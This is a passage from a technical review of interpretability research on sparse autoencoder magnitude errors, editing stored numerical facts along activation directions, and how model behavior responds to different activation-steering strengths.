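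The TopK magnitudes had no average bias, yet refitting them still removed almost two thirds of the error. Many individual magnitudes must therefore have been wrong, with the overestimates and underestimates canceling out. So shrinkage may not account for all of the 91% in the L1 SAE, since refitting also corrects other magnitude errors.

The test keeps the set of active features fixed, so it can't detect a feature that should have been active but wasn't. In one of Bal's TopK SAEs, 2 of the 22 well-represented features had a near-perfect match among the decoder's directions, but the matching SAE feature was never active when the original feature was present. In both cases the matching direction pointed the opposite way from the original, and a non-negative activation can't produce a negative multiple of a direction.

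### Errors from a one-step encoder

Bal attributes the remaining TopK error to imperfect training. The encoder may also contribute, because it computes each reading in a single step instead of searching for the best combination of features. Suppose three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, and the encoder reads each one by projecting the activation onto its direction.

| True values | Readings after setting negatives to zero |
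|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

The encoder is correct when one feature is active, but it halves both values when two are active, even without a penalty. No other reading vectors and constants would give the correct values in every row for all three features. A Gated SAE could output a constant 1 whenever a feature is present, but its output would then be the same for 0.5 and 1. Searching for the smallest non-negative values that reproduce the activation gives the correct answer in every row.

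O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a general version of this result. When features outnumber dimensions and two or more are active at once, an encoder with one linear step followed by a fixed nonlinear function can't recover all the feature values, even in cases where a search could. The difference between the encoder's output and the best solution is called the amortization gap, because the encoder learns one formula in advance instead of solving a new problem for each input.

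In synthetic tests with 16 features in 8 dimensions and 3 active at a time, recovered values correlated better with the true ones when a search replaced the encoder. The encoder's error is distinct from uniform shrinkage, because a correlation doesn't change when every value shrinks by the same factor or the same amount.

The evidence from language models is less clear. On GPT-2 activations, an encoder with an extra layer had a slightly lower error than a standard one (0.055 compared with 0.061), while a search method had a higher error (0.070). O'Neill and colleagues say they hadn't optimized the search for this scale, and they didn't test TopK or JumpReLU. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues also replaced encoders with a search, and their results suggest the gap between the two is smaller for Gated SAEs than for standard ones.

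Researchers disagree about whether a better encoder would describe the network better. One argument for the simple encoder is that a network probably can't use features that only a repeated search can recover. O'Neill and colleagues reply that limiting the encoder this way is too strict, because activations come from many layers of computation. In the example, the earlier layers wrote the true value of 1, but a later layer that projects onto the feature's direction receives 0.5. The correct number depends on whether we are asking what the network stored or what a later layer reads.

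### Accurate coefficients and their meaning

Correcting all these errors would show how much of a direction is in an activation, but not what that amount means. If a network stores only whether coffee is present, an unbiased coffee feature has the same activation for a passing mention as for an essay on espresso. If the network stores its confidence that coffee is present, removing the bias makes the activation a more accurate measure of that confidence. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, uses TopK to avoid shrinkage and says that this lets the SAE learn "precise feature strengths". The refitting results support the weaker claim that the strengths have little average bias. Even precise strengths needn't measure how strong a concept is.

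Features can also mix concepts without any L1 penalty. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that reconstruction error causes an SAE with too few features to merge correlated ones. If a coffee feature also covered cups, a mention of a cup could raise its activation, and a reader could mistake the increase for stronger coffee.

In a blind comparison of 342 features from Gated and standard SAEs, raters found the Gated features slightly easier to interpret, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The raters focused on each feature's strongest examples, so the comparison didn't test whether intermediate activation levels were more meaningful in Gated SAEs.

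*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman et al., 2026) lets Gated SAE features take negative values. An ordinary SAE has to split a scale such as "pressure too low" to "pressure too high" between two features, each of which is zero on the other's half. The new design can store the whole scale in one feature and doesn't subtract the threshold from its magnitude. In a blind check, however, the positive and negative sides of a feature rarely had recognizably opposite meanings. A feature can therefore accurately measure a change from −1 to 1 along a direction even when that change isn't an increase in any one property.

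## Changing a stored value by moving along its direction

Reading a value accurately from a direction doesn't show whether or how the model uses that direction. To test this, Heinzerling and Inui moved a name's activation along a direction and recorded the number the model then gave for a fact such as the person's year of birth. Their definition of a monotonic representation requires only that values stay in order.

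### Finding directions that predict the answer

For each of six properties, Heinzerling and Inui took 1,000 popular people or places and asked a model questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They saved the activation of the name's last token, 30% of the way through the layers, and fitted a partial least squares regression (PLS) to predict the model's own answer, whether or not it was correct. PLS finds directions along which the activations vary together with the answer, so it needs fewer directions than principal component analysis, which doesn't use the answer.

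In Llama 2 13B, seven PLS components predicted the stated birth year with an R² of 0.91. The best R² was between 0.79 and 0.84 for year of death, latitude, longitude and population, but only 0.43 for elevation. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B gave similar results, and Falcon 7B did worse on every property.

The researchers then added a multiple of one component's direction to the activations of 100 names left out of the regression. They used 80 different multiples, covering the range of values ordinary names have along that component. They edited up to four tokens around the name, and made the same change in five neighboring layers because later layers can partly undo an edit.

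### Karl Popper's year of birth

Without an edit, Llama 2 13B correctly answers 1902. These are some of its answers after edits along two of the components, with strengths rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

| Strength | Component 1 | Component 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |
| 0.7 | 1941 | 1968 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1929 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| −0.1 | 1887 | 1882 |
| −0.3 | 1883 | 1882 |
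| −0.5 | 1619 | 1882 |
| −0.8 | 1888 | 1880 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |

Positive edits along component 1 make the year later in three jumps, with no change in between. Negative edits are less orderly, with the answer falling to the 1880s, then to 1619, returning to 1888 and ending at 1815. Component 5 keeps the years in better order, although one of its answers, 2012, is 18 years after Popper's death.

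Some of the disorder may come from edits that are too strong. Each edit adds to the projection Popper's activation already has, so a strong edit can take the total outside the range of projections for real names.

### Jumps and rank correlations

Heinzerling and Inui measured success with the Spearman correlation between the strength of the edit and the stated number. For Popper, it was 0.91 along component 1 and 0.98 along component 5. These figures sound like evidence of a smooth scale, but a few jumps can produce them too. If the answer rises through k plateaus of equal width, the correlation is approximately √(1 − 1/k²):

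| Plateaus | Jumps | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.98 |

The average correlation for birth year was 0.84, which is compatible with a switch that has only an "earlier" and a "later" setting. The list of answers is better evidence against a switch, because it includes more than two birth years for Popper.

The population of Zittau, a German town, shows how uneven the jumps can be. Without an edit, the model outputs 40,000. An edit of 0.1 changes this to 10 million, 0.2 to 1.3 billion and 0.5 to 7.5 billion, where it stays for larger edits. The correlation is 0.98. The steps would be uneven on a logarithmic scale too, because going from 0 to 0.1 multiplies the population by 250, while going from 0 to −1 only divides it by about 3, to 12,000.

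Heinzerling and Inui point out that 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion have been the populations of China and the Earth, so both numbers are probably frequent in the training data. They also suspect that tokenization plays a part. A model writes a long number as several tokens, and an edit changes the answer only if it changes which token comes next. In a Qwen3-4B example from *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), two edits both changed the first digit of the answer 17 to a 2, but the complete answers were 24 and 27.

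The stored value could therefore change smoothly even though the answer jumps. Recording the probability of every possible year at each strength would help settle this, because the probabilities could shift gradually while the most likely year stays the same.

### Why several directions change the same year

Moving along each of the first six components changed the birth year the model gave for Popper, though the sixth had little effect. The model could still store only one birth year. Suppose later layers read the year with a single vector r of length 1. Adding α units of a direction u changes the reading by α(r · u), so every direction that isn't perpendicular to r has some effect. Six perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of about 0.41 with r, because their squared cosines can add up to 1 and 6 × 0.41² is about 1.

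PLS also ranks components by how closely they vary with the answers across ordinary names, not by how much they affect those answers. If most footballers in the sample were born recently, for example, the first component might partly track profession. This could be why the fifth component gave more orderly results than the first.

However, a single reading vector can't explain why moving along component 2 raised the year as far as 1955 but never lowered it below 1902. The years may lie on a curve, so that a straight push follows the curve for a while in one direction but leaves it in the other.

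### Differences between properties, and side effects

The properties that PLS predicts best aren't always the easiest to edit. These are the results for four of them in Llama 2 13B:

| Property | R² of the PLS prediction | Average rank correlation after edits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Population | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 0.55 |

Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the model encodes population and longitude less well, since edits to them had less orderly effects. Elevation is a problem for this explanation, because it was predicted least accurately of the four properties, yet edits to it had the most orderly effects. A direction that encoded only "larger number" could produce this result, since moving along it could reliably raise the stated elevation without the direction encoding any particular town's elevation accurately.

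The side effects support this possibility. After editing along one property's direction, the researchers also asked the model about other properties. The average rank correlation was 0.65 for the target property and 0.53 for the others in Llama 2 7B, and 0.85 and 0.58 in the 13B model. The 0.85 is hard to reconcile with the low values for population and longitude, so the larger model's edits may be less specific than this comparison implies.

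Some side effects are reasonable. Moving a person's birth by a century should also move their death, and edits to birth year did change the year of death, with a rank correlation of 0.68. But rank correlation doesn't measure the size of a side effect. It would be 1 even if an edit raised a town's population only from 40,000 to 40,100, in regular steps.

Heinzerling and Inui propose that the smaller model has a general small-to-large direction, which it converts into years, meters or people depending on the question. If so, a projection of a given size does not correspond to one fixed quantity. They leave open whether a shift along the direction that adds 100 years to a date would add 100 meters to an elevation or an amount that is similarly large for elevations.

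### Moving an item through a list

The position of an item in a list is easier to check, because it can take only a few values. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) gave Llama 2 7B texts that placed seven objects in seven boxes, such as coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M. Each text ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box Z contains the". In layer 8, the first principal component of the activations for the box in that sentence sorted the boxes by the order in which the text mentioned them.

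The researchers then moved the activation for the first box along this direction in equal steps. In one text, the answers were:

| Steps | Object at that place in the list | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | coffee | coffee |
| 1 | stone | stone |
| 2 | map | map |
| 3 | coat | map |
| 4 | string | string |
| 5 | watch | watch |
| 6 | meat | meat |

The map appears twice, and the coat never appears. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the list covers a range of values along the direction, so a step can end in the same range or skip one. Across many texts, each object's logit was highest at roughly the number of steps that matched its place. They chose the step size separately for each model rather than predicting it. But one step size worked for the whole list, which suggests that the places are about equally far apart.

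The logit of a middle object rises and then falls, which a linear readout of position can't produce by itself. Competition between the objects could produce this. Suppose the box has position q along the direction, and the model gives the object in place k the score qk − k²/2. This equals q²/2 − (q − k)²/2, so the object whose place is closest to q has the highest score. For example, with q = 2.4, the scores for places 1, 2 and 3 are 1.9, 2.8 and 2.7, and the model would choose the object in place 2.

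Dai and colleagues tested whether the direction encodes a box's order or the number of tokens before it. When they put filler such as "I see that" before the list, the projection still correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the number of added tokens. The edits also worked much as before when they inserted a run of "ah, ah" after the first box. They found similar order directions in Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models.

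This code is less reliable in longer lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models by copying the last token's whole activation from one prompt into another, rather than moving it along a direction. In lists of 20 groups, position determined the answer near the beginning and end, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behavior. Many other answers came from places near the intended one. The models also found answers using the name in the question or a direct pointer to the answer. Positions near the middle of a long list therefore seem to be encoded only approximately.

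### Edits that change "more" to "less"

Many later experiments check only the direction of a change. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024) asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters which of two people was born first. Moving the second person's activation along the first PLS component changed the yes-or-no answer more often than moving it in a random direction. For latitude, the difference was much smaller. The measure counted every changed answer without checking that a later birth year changed the answer to "later". *On Temporal Binding in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) does check the direction. Pushing a sound's time code toward the start or end of a recording shifted the models' answers toward "before" or "after".

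English speakers can say "gave her a book" or "gave a book to her", and verbs differ in how strongly they favor each form. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) took activations from sentences with one verb and added them to the activations for sentences with another. Adding activations from verbs that favored the form with "to" made Llama 2 13B more likely to use that form in the new sentence.

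They then used a regression to edit the stored preference. If the regression's direction is β, its current reading is η and the target is η*, the smallest change that produces the target reading is

(η* − η)β / ‖β‖²

In one condition, each verb's preference b became 1 − b, so a verb at 0.8 moved to 0.2 and a verb at 0.4 moved to 0.6. This reversed the relation between the original preferences and the effects on new sentences. Setting every verb to the same extreme almost removed the differences between verbs. Moving every verb by the same amount along the direction couldn't do this, because each verb needed a different change.

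The regression outputs 0.2 after such an edit because the researchers calculated the edit to produce that value. They checked whether the model's preferences followed the right trend across verbs, but not whether each preference changed by a predicted amount.

### Edits that produce a chosen number

An edit is calibrated if a researcher can predict the resulting number in advance. For Popper, an edit of strength 1.0 along component 1 changes the model's output from 1902 to 1941, an increase of 39 years. If the effect were linear, a strength of 0.5 would give about 1921, and −1.0 would give 1863. The model output 1932 and 1815. The effect is roughly monotonic in this case, but it isn't calibrated to a linear scale.

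*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* tries to change a model's stored release date for a song, film or book to a chosen year. It adds a vector for the target year, rather than moving along one fixed direction, and measures the probability that the model answers within two years of the target. The edits worked in some cases, but success depended heavily on the layer and the year.

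Swapping stored values between problems has worked better. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 4 12B addition and subtraction problems with answers from 0 to 99, as text or as pictures. They replaced one problem's coordinates in a 22-dimensional subspace with those from another problem. The model then wrote the other problem's exact answer 69 to 86% of the time.

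Nine of those dimensions separate the digits the model could write next, and the other 13 hold information about the rest of the number. When two answers shared a first digit, swapping only those 13 dimensions left that digit unchanged but produced the intended second digit 77.6% of the time. Pushing along one direction before the model writes the first digit could therefore change part of a number without consistently changing the rest.

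Juan and colleagues also found that the length of a change depends on how the problem is presented. The change from 52 to 71, for example, points in a different direction for pictures than for text, and their fitted scales imply that it is about 0.7 times as long for pictures. Rotating a change from one format to match the other recovered 72% of the normal effect, and rescaling it as well raised this to 91%. A conversion from projection to number that works for text would therefore give the wrong amount for pictures.

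### What a correct prediction would prove

Making the model give a later birth year by pushing along a direction doesn't show that the direction encodes years. It could encode the model's confidence that Popper belongs to the twentieth century, or a general tendency toward large numbers. Pushing along either could change his birth year from 1902 to 1941. If the direction does encode years, a push that changes 1902 to 1932 should also change 1850 to 1880. A researcher can test this by fitting the conversion from push size to years on some people, then using it to predict the new birth years of others. Correct predictions would make the other explanations much less likely.

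Copying one number's coordinates into another problem is a weaker test of a scale than averaging the stored values of two numbers. Even if copying gives exactly the right answer, a network with a separate, unrelated vector for each of 100 numbers would pass the same test. If the stored values for 1900 and 1940 were averaged, a network with a linear scale should output 1920, while one with a separate vector for each year would more likely output 1900 or 1940.

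The new value should also affect every answer that depends on it. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested this with prompts rather than edits to activations. Telling models that it was a different year changed the year they stated in 94.6% of cases, but changed the year implied by their verb tense in only 1.7%. An edit to Popper's birth year could have the same limitation, so a researcher should also ask the model how old Popper was in 1950 and whether he was born before Einstein.

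## How behavior responds to steering strength

Researchers who steer a model at several strengths can draw a dose-response curve, which plots some measure of behavior against the steering coefficient α. The measure might be the probability of the answer "Yes" or a rating of how strongly the model's text shows a trait. When the behavior is a number, such as a birth year, researchers can compare the amount of steering with the amount the number changes. Most traits have no such units, so researchers have to use the shape of the curve as evidence instead.

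### A straight line behind an S-shaped curve

Suppose a model has to say whether the water in a story is warm, and its log-odds of answering "Yes" are −4 + α. Every unit of α then adds the same amount to the log-odds, so the internal quantity is perfectly graded. The probability of "Yes" is still an S-shaped function of α:

| α | Log-odds | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.12 |
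| 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.98 |

Raising the steering strength from 0 to 2 adds 0.10 to the probability of the behavior, and raising it from 2 to 4 adds 0.38. The model contains no threshold, although a graph of the probability seems to show one near 4. Plotting the log-odds instead removes the bend. If the model did contain a threshold, the log-odds would jump too.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues found this kind of curve in Llama-3.1-8B (*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, 2025). They asked the model whether it would make certain statements, such as ones typical of a psychopath or moral nihilist persona. "Yes" matched the persona for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a general tendency to say "Yes" couldn't explain the results. The log-odds of the matching answer rose roughly linearly with the steering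 coefficient when the coefficient was between −3 and 3 for three personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for two others. At larger coefficients, this linear pattern no longer held.

The prompts also included up to 128 example answers. Examples and steering each added their own amount to the log-odds. In the toy model, examples that add 2 to the log-odds would raise the probability at α = 2 from 0.12 to 0.50 and move the midpoint of the curve from 4 to 2. The coefficient at which behavior seems to flip therefore depends on the prompt as well as the direction. Predictions from a formula with four fitted parameters had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's average probabilities at held-out coefficients.

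Bigelow and colleagues interpret the log-odds as the model's belief in a persona, which is a version of the confidence reading. But the formula would fit equally well if the direction encoded how psychopathic the persona is, provided that each equal increase in psychopathy added the same amount to the log-odds of a matching answer. The model chooses between only two answers, so its choices can't show whether steering makes it more confident in the persona or makes the persona more extreme.

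A smooth average doesn't prove that the internal quantity is graded. Each of 100 prompts could flip abruptly from "No" to "Yes" at a different steering strength. If 12 had flipped by α = 2, 50 by α = 4 and 88 by α = 6, their average would match the table. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to averages, and they note that it fits these better than it fits the raw data. Curves for individual prompts would better show whether each answer changes gradually.

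### Rise, peak and fall

Over a wider range of steering strengths, the expression of many traits peaks and then declines. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors with coefficients from 1 to 20. The behaviors included personality traits, pirate and vegan personas, public figures such as Marie Curie, deception, and formatting habits. GPT-4.1 rated each answer from 0 to 100 on expression of the trait, coherence, and relevance to the question.

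As the steering coefficient increased, trait ratings typically rose, peaked at low to moderate values and then fell. Coherence and relevance dropped steadily, approaching zero at the largest coefficients. Across all steered answers, coherence averaged 49 and relevance 44. When the researchers instead told models in the prompt how to behave, coherence averaged about 88 and relevance 79 to 82.

A minority of traits, mainly formatting habits, benefited from stronger steering. This may be because a text can keep double spaces between its sentences after it has stopped making sense, whereas a vegan's argument has to be intelligible. But steering toward capital letters, also a formatting habit, often did worse than a plain instruction. Steering toward public figures did worst overall, and the answers deteriorated early as strength increased. The ranking of the other categories is unclear. Personas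 such as pirates reached higher peaks than personality traits in the analysis of coefficients, but in the overall comparison personality traits averaged 90.8 and personas 67.1.

The decline at high doses is weak evidence about what the direction encodes if the text has become incoherent. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise and fall across 100 concepts in two models. A language model labeled each output as normal, related to the target concept, or corrupted. An output that expressed the concept in broken text could count only as corrupted, so the share of successful outputs had to fall as corruption spread.

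A rise and fall can also occur without any damage. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyze a simplified model in which steering multiplies the probability of each word z by a factor and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1:

new probability of z ∝ old probability of z × exp(α M(z))

M(z) measures how much more likely the word is in the texts that express the concept than in the contrasting texts used to build the steering vector. In this invented example, M is 0 for "cold", 1 for "warm" and 2 for "boiling".

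| α | "cold" | "warm" | "boiling" | "warm" or "boiling" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.998 |

The probability of "warm" peaks at α = 3 and then falls because "boiling" grows faster. In general, a word's probability peaks when its M equals the average M of all words, weighted by their current probabilities. That average keeps rising with α, so only the words with the highest M never decline. The combined probability of "warm" and "boiling" rises steadily, so a researcher who counted both words together would not see the peak.

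M depends on which texts a word appears in, not on temperature, so the shift from "warm" to "boiling" doesn't show that steering makes the water hotter. "Boiling" could have a higher M just because it rarely appears in texts about cold things, which makes it stronger evidence of warmth.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove their results for a model that has learned its training data perfectly, and they assume each word belongs to exactly one concept. They acknowledge that real concepts don't divide the vocabulary this way, but report that tests on eleven language models agree with the predictions. Where each peak falls depends on the context, so a coefficient that suits one prompt may be too strong for another.

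### Inputs that move the opposite way

The average response to steering can rise even when many inputs move in the opposite direction. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and attitudes in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. For each question, they measured how much steering changed the logit of the desired answer relative to the other one. On average, steering shifted the logits toward the desired answer, but for about a third of the questions it shifted them away. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across the datasets.

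If two thirds of the inputs gain 1.5 logits and one third lose 1.5, the average gain is 0.5. That average could look like a weak effect on every input, even though each one changed by 1.5. Most of the experiments used a coefficient of 1, so they don't show whether a larger coefficient would reverse the losses or deepen them.

If every later layer responded to the projection in the same linear way, adding the same steering vector would shift every logit difference by the same amount, and this split couldn't occur. Normalization is one possible cause. Suppose an activation is rescaled to length 1, and the logit difference in favor of the desired answer is proportional to the rescaled activation's first number. Adding the steering vector (1, 8) moves the activation (−5, 10) to (−4, 18), which raises the rescaled first number from −0.45 to −0.22. It moves (5, 10) to (6, 18), which lowers the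 rescaled first number from 0.45 to 0.32, even though the raw projection onto the first axis rises by 1 in both cases. Braun and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

They looked instead for properties of the training data that predict success. Each steering vector is an average of differences between activations with the desired answer and activations with the other answer. Take two toy datasets with two differences each:

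| Dataset | Training differences | Length of each | Average | Cosine of each with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) | 1.02 | (1, 0) | 0.98 |
| B | (0.2, 1) and (0.2, −1) | 1.02 | (0.2, 0) | 0.20 |

The differences have the same length in both datasets, but they point in similar directions only in A. Across the real datasets, steering tended to have larger effects and move fewer inputs the wrong way when the differences were more closely aligned, and when the two groups of activations were better separated along the steering direction. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behavior.

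The size of the gap between the two groups seems to predict behavior poorly. Across 50 behaviors, Bas and Novak found a correlation of −0.045 between gap size and the average trait rating. Gao and colleagues say this conflicts with the result on separation, but the two measures differ. Braun and colleagues divide the gap by the spread within each group, so a gap of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 4, while a gap of 10 with a standard deviation of 10 scores 1. Bas and Novak also describe their measure in two ways, as a difference between activations and as a difference between the trait ratings of the training examples. The second wouldn't measure distance in activation space. Together the studies suggest that agreement matters more than the size of the gap, but neither compares the two on the same behaviors.

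### Graded doses for "warm" and "some"

If someone says that some pets sleep in the sun, people usually infer that not all of them do. Other pairs of weaker and stronger words produce this kind of inference less often. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (Cho, 2026) varies steering strength continuously to test whether language models reflect these differences.

The dataset has 121 word pairs, such as some–all, warm–hot and big–enormous. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote sets of three sentences: one with the weaker word, one with the stronger word, and one that negates the stronger word ("Not all pets prefer to sleep in the sun"). Cho subtracts the activations for the stronger-word sentences from those for the negated sentences to get a single steering direction for every pair. Cho then adds a multiple of this direction to the activations for the weaker-word sentence and checks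 whether the result has a higher cosine similarity with the negated sentence or the stronger-word sentence.

One condition used the same steering strength for every pair, and the other set the strength by a grade from A to E, with A the strongest. Both conditions moved many more sentences toward "not all" in all four models. The table gives the rank correlation between the pairs' preferences before and after steering.

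| Model | Same dose for every pair | Dose by grade |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2 | −0.01 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| OLMo | −0.02 | 0.38 |

Cho concludes that the models encode graded sensitivity to these inferences and that graded steering recovers it, but the design can't show this because Cho set the doses according to the grades. Pairs that got a larger dose moved further, which would also happen in a model that didn't encode the grades. The correlations with the preferences before steering weakly suggest that those preferences already followed the grades to some extent. Giving every pair the same dose may have hidden this order by pushing almost every pair to the "not all" side.

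The overall shift is also close to automatic. If the "not all" sentence is at (1, 1) and the "all" sentence is at (1, −1), the direction from "all" to "not all" is (0, 2). A sentence at (2, −0.5) starts out closer to "all", and adding half of the direction moves it to (2, 0.5), which is closer to "not all". Cho edits activations after extracting them and never passes the edited ones through the rest of the model, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would interpret the sentence differently.

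The grades are doubtful for at least one pair. Cho cites earlier work with human participants in which "warm" rarely suggested "not hot", yet warm–hot is in grade B, the second strongest. A more informative experiment would gradually raise the same dose for every pair, record the dose at which the model's answer changes, and compare those doses with human judgments. The graded quantity would still be how readily people infer "not hot" from "warm", which is closer to confidence in an inference than to a temperature.

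### An axis and what lies around it

Gao and colleagues propose that the variation between inputs comes from the part of a steering vector that is perpendicular to the ideal path. For a given prompt, this path runs from the current activation to one that leads to a fluent answer expressing the target concept. They model the path as the axis of a cylinder.

Suppose the axis is (1, 0, 0). The steering vectors (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0) have the same length and the same projection onto the axis, so these measures don't distinguish them. On the cylindrical account, one may still bring out the concept early while the other delays or suppresses it, depending on where the perpendicular part points. The perpendicular part helps if it mainly adds the target concept and interferes if it mainly adds competing concepts. The helpful angles differ from prompt to prompt, and Gao and colleagues argue that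 the axis and the steering vector aren't enough to determine them.

The account assumes that the difference is a sum of concept vectors, which may overlap. The parts of these vectors perpendicular to the axis must then cancel. For example, if the second coordinate is the perpendicular part, (3, 1) and (2, −1) add up to (5, 0). But any vectors that add up to the axis cancel in this way, whatever they represent, so the cancellation isn't evidence that the model has such concepts. The account also simplifies by reducing all the perpendicular dimensions to a single plane.

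The researchers looked for the structure in Gemma 2B by optimizing steering vectors of 20 different lengths for each prompt. They used the main direction among these vectors as the axis and the next two as the plane, then measured the loss on a target answer at many points around the axis. The table compares the results with those for random directions.

| Range of the average loss | Optimized directions | Random directions |
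|---|---|---|
| Along the axis | 6.05 | 1.59 |
| Between angles around the axis | 0.51 | 0.07 |

The angle matters more than it does for random directions, but its effect is only about a twelfth that of position along the axis. Every optimization started from the same difference vector, scaled to a different length, so the vectors lay on one line before training. This makes it less surprising that the main direction accounted for 79% of the variance among the optimized vectors.

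In another test, the researchers gradually removed the perpendicular part of ordinary steering vectors. The concept then appeared only at higher coefficients, and the outputs stayed coherent for longer. This fits the account, but removing the perpendicular part also shortens the vector. For example, a vector with 3 units along the axis and 4 perpendicular to it shrinks from length 5 to length 3. Replacing the removed part with a random perpendicular vector of the same length would show whether its direction matters.

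The formula for the strength of the effect is harder to accept. It makes the effect proportional to sinᵐθ cosⁿθ, where θ is the angle between the steering vector and the axis, and m and n are positive. A vector exactly along the axis should then have no effect, because sin 0 = 0. Yet the same paper describes a push along the axis as the ideal way to produce the concept, sufficient without any perpendicular part. The formula may still describe the effect at the intermediate angles of real steering vectors, but the researchers searched for the exponents that gave the best correlation, which makes a good fit easier to obtain.

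Finally, they found that the concept didn't appear at similar doses in prompts with similar axes (a correlation of −0.034). The account predicts this, but so would any account in which the dose depends little on the axis. Gao and colleagues call the hypothesis a conceptual framework rather than something researchers can verify directly. Their evidence makes it plausible that the perpendicular part of a push matters, but not that activations have a cylindrical structure. If the perpendicular part matters, two pushes that raise a projection by the same amount can have different effects.

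### Doses outside the natural range

An activation has a projection onto the steering direction even before steering, and steering may move that projection to values that no ordinary text produces. If the steering vector is the positive group's average minus the negative group's, and projections are scaled so that these averages fall at +1 and −1, a coefficient of 1 raises any activation's projection by 2. This moves the projection of an average negative example to that of an average positive one.

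The next table applies this conversion to the coefficients in several experiments. The converted values are correct if each study added the difference vector at full length, as the formulas or descriptions suggest.

| Experiment | Coefficient | New position of an activation at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues, most tests | 1 | +1 |
| Bigelow and colleagues, upper end of the S-curve | 3 | +5 |
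| Gao and colleagues, all prompt tokens | 5 | +9 |
| Bas and Novak, largest dose | 20 | +39 |
| Gao and colleagues, last prompt token of Llama 2 7B | 80 | +159 |

In the datasets that Braun and colleagues found easiest to steer, natural activations cluster tightly around −1 and +1, far from +39. If the gap between the averages is a tenth of the length of the rest of the activation, normalization after steering with a coefficient of 20 also shrinks the other content to less than half its size. So the loss of coherence at high coefficients isn't surprising, and it doesn't show how the model uses smaller differences, such as the one between −1 and 0.

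Coefficients from different studies aren't directly comparable, because the effect also depends on how many tokens are steered. Gao and colleagues capped each method's coefficient at roughly the value where most outputs began to break down. In Llama 2 7B, the cap was 3 when they steered every token, 5 when they steered all the prompt tokens, and 80 when they steered only the last prompt token.

Steering with SAE features often deliberately goes beyond the natural range, whereas the birth-year edits stayed within it. Ronge and colleagues describe how Anthropic researchers fixed a "transit infrastructure" feature of Claude 3 Sonnet at five times its maximum activation. When asked for the best way to a nearby grocery store, the model originally suggested walking. With the feature fixed, it suggested walking across the bridge. This shows that the feature can influence the answer, but not what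 effect the difference between 20% and 60% of the maximum has in ordinary text. In their own tests on Llama 3.1, Ronge and colleagues found that steering effects depended heavily on the layer, strength and context.

Recent studies of unsteered activations have found projections that correlate with human ratings of words and with the difficulty of competition problems. But these are properties of the input, not the degree of a trait in the model's behavior. In the experiment on risk-taking after losses, unsteered projections separated the two kinds of prompt but barely predicted the wagers. *Stories in Space* uses probes to read emotions from unsteered stories and also steers the emotions at several strengths. The effect changed systematically with strength, but steering toward sadness also affected anger, and the probes' readings were initially miscalibrated.

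No published study seems to have compared the natural range of a projection with the steering strengths used for the same trait. This comparison would be a strong test of whether the direction causes the natural differences in behavior. Suppose unsteered texts with projections of 0.2 and 0.6 lead to answers that people rate 20 and 60 for warmth. If the direction causes the whole difference, adding 0.4 to the first text's projection should raise its answer's rating to about 60. If it takes an addition of 4 to reach that rating, most of the natural difference probably comes from other parts of the activation that vary along with the projection.

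### Separating the four readings

Researchers could learn more from dose-response curves by recording two outcomes instead of one. Suppose a model continues the sentence "She stepped into the bath and", and steering pushes it along a warmth direction. One outcome is the share of continuations in which the water is warm at all. The other is the average temperature in those continuations. For doses within the natural range, the readings predict:

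| Reading | Share with warm water | Temperature when the water is warm |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Jumps at one dose for each prompt | Stays the same |
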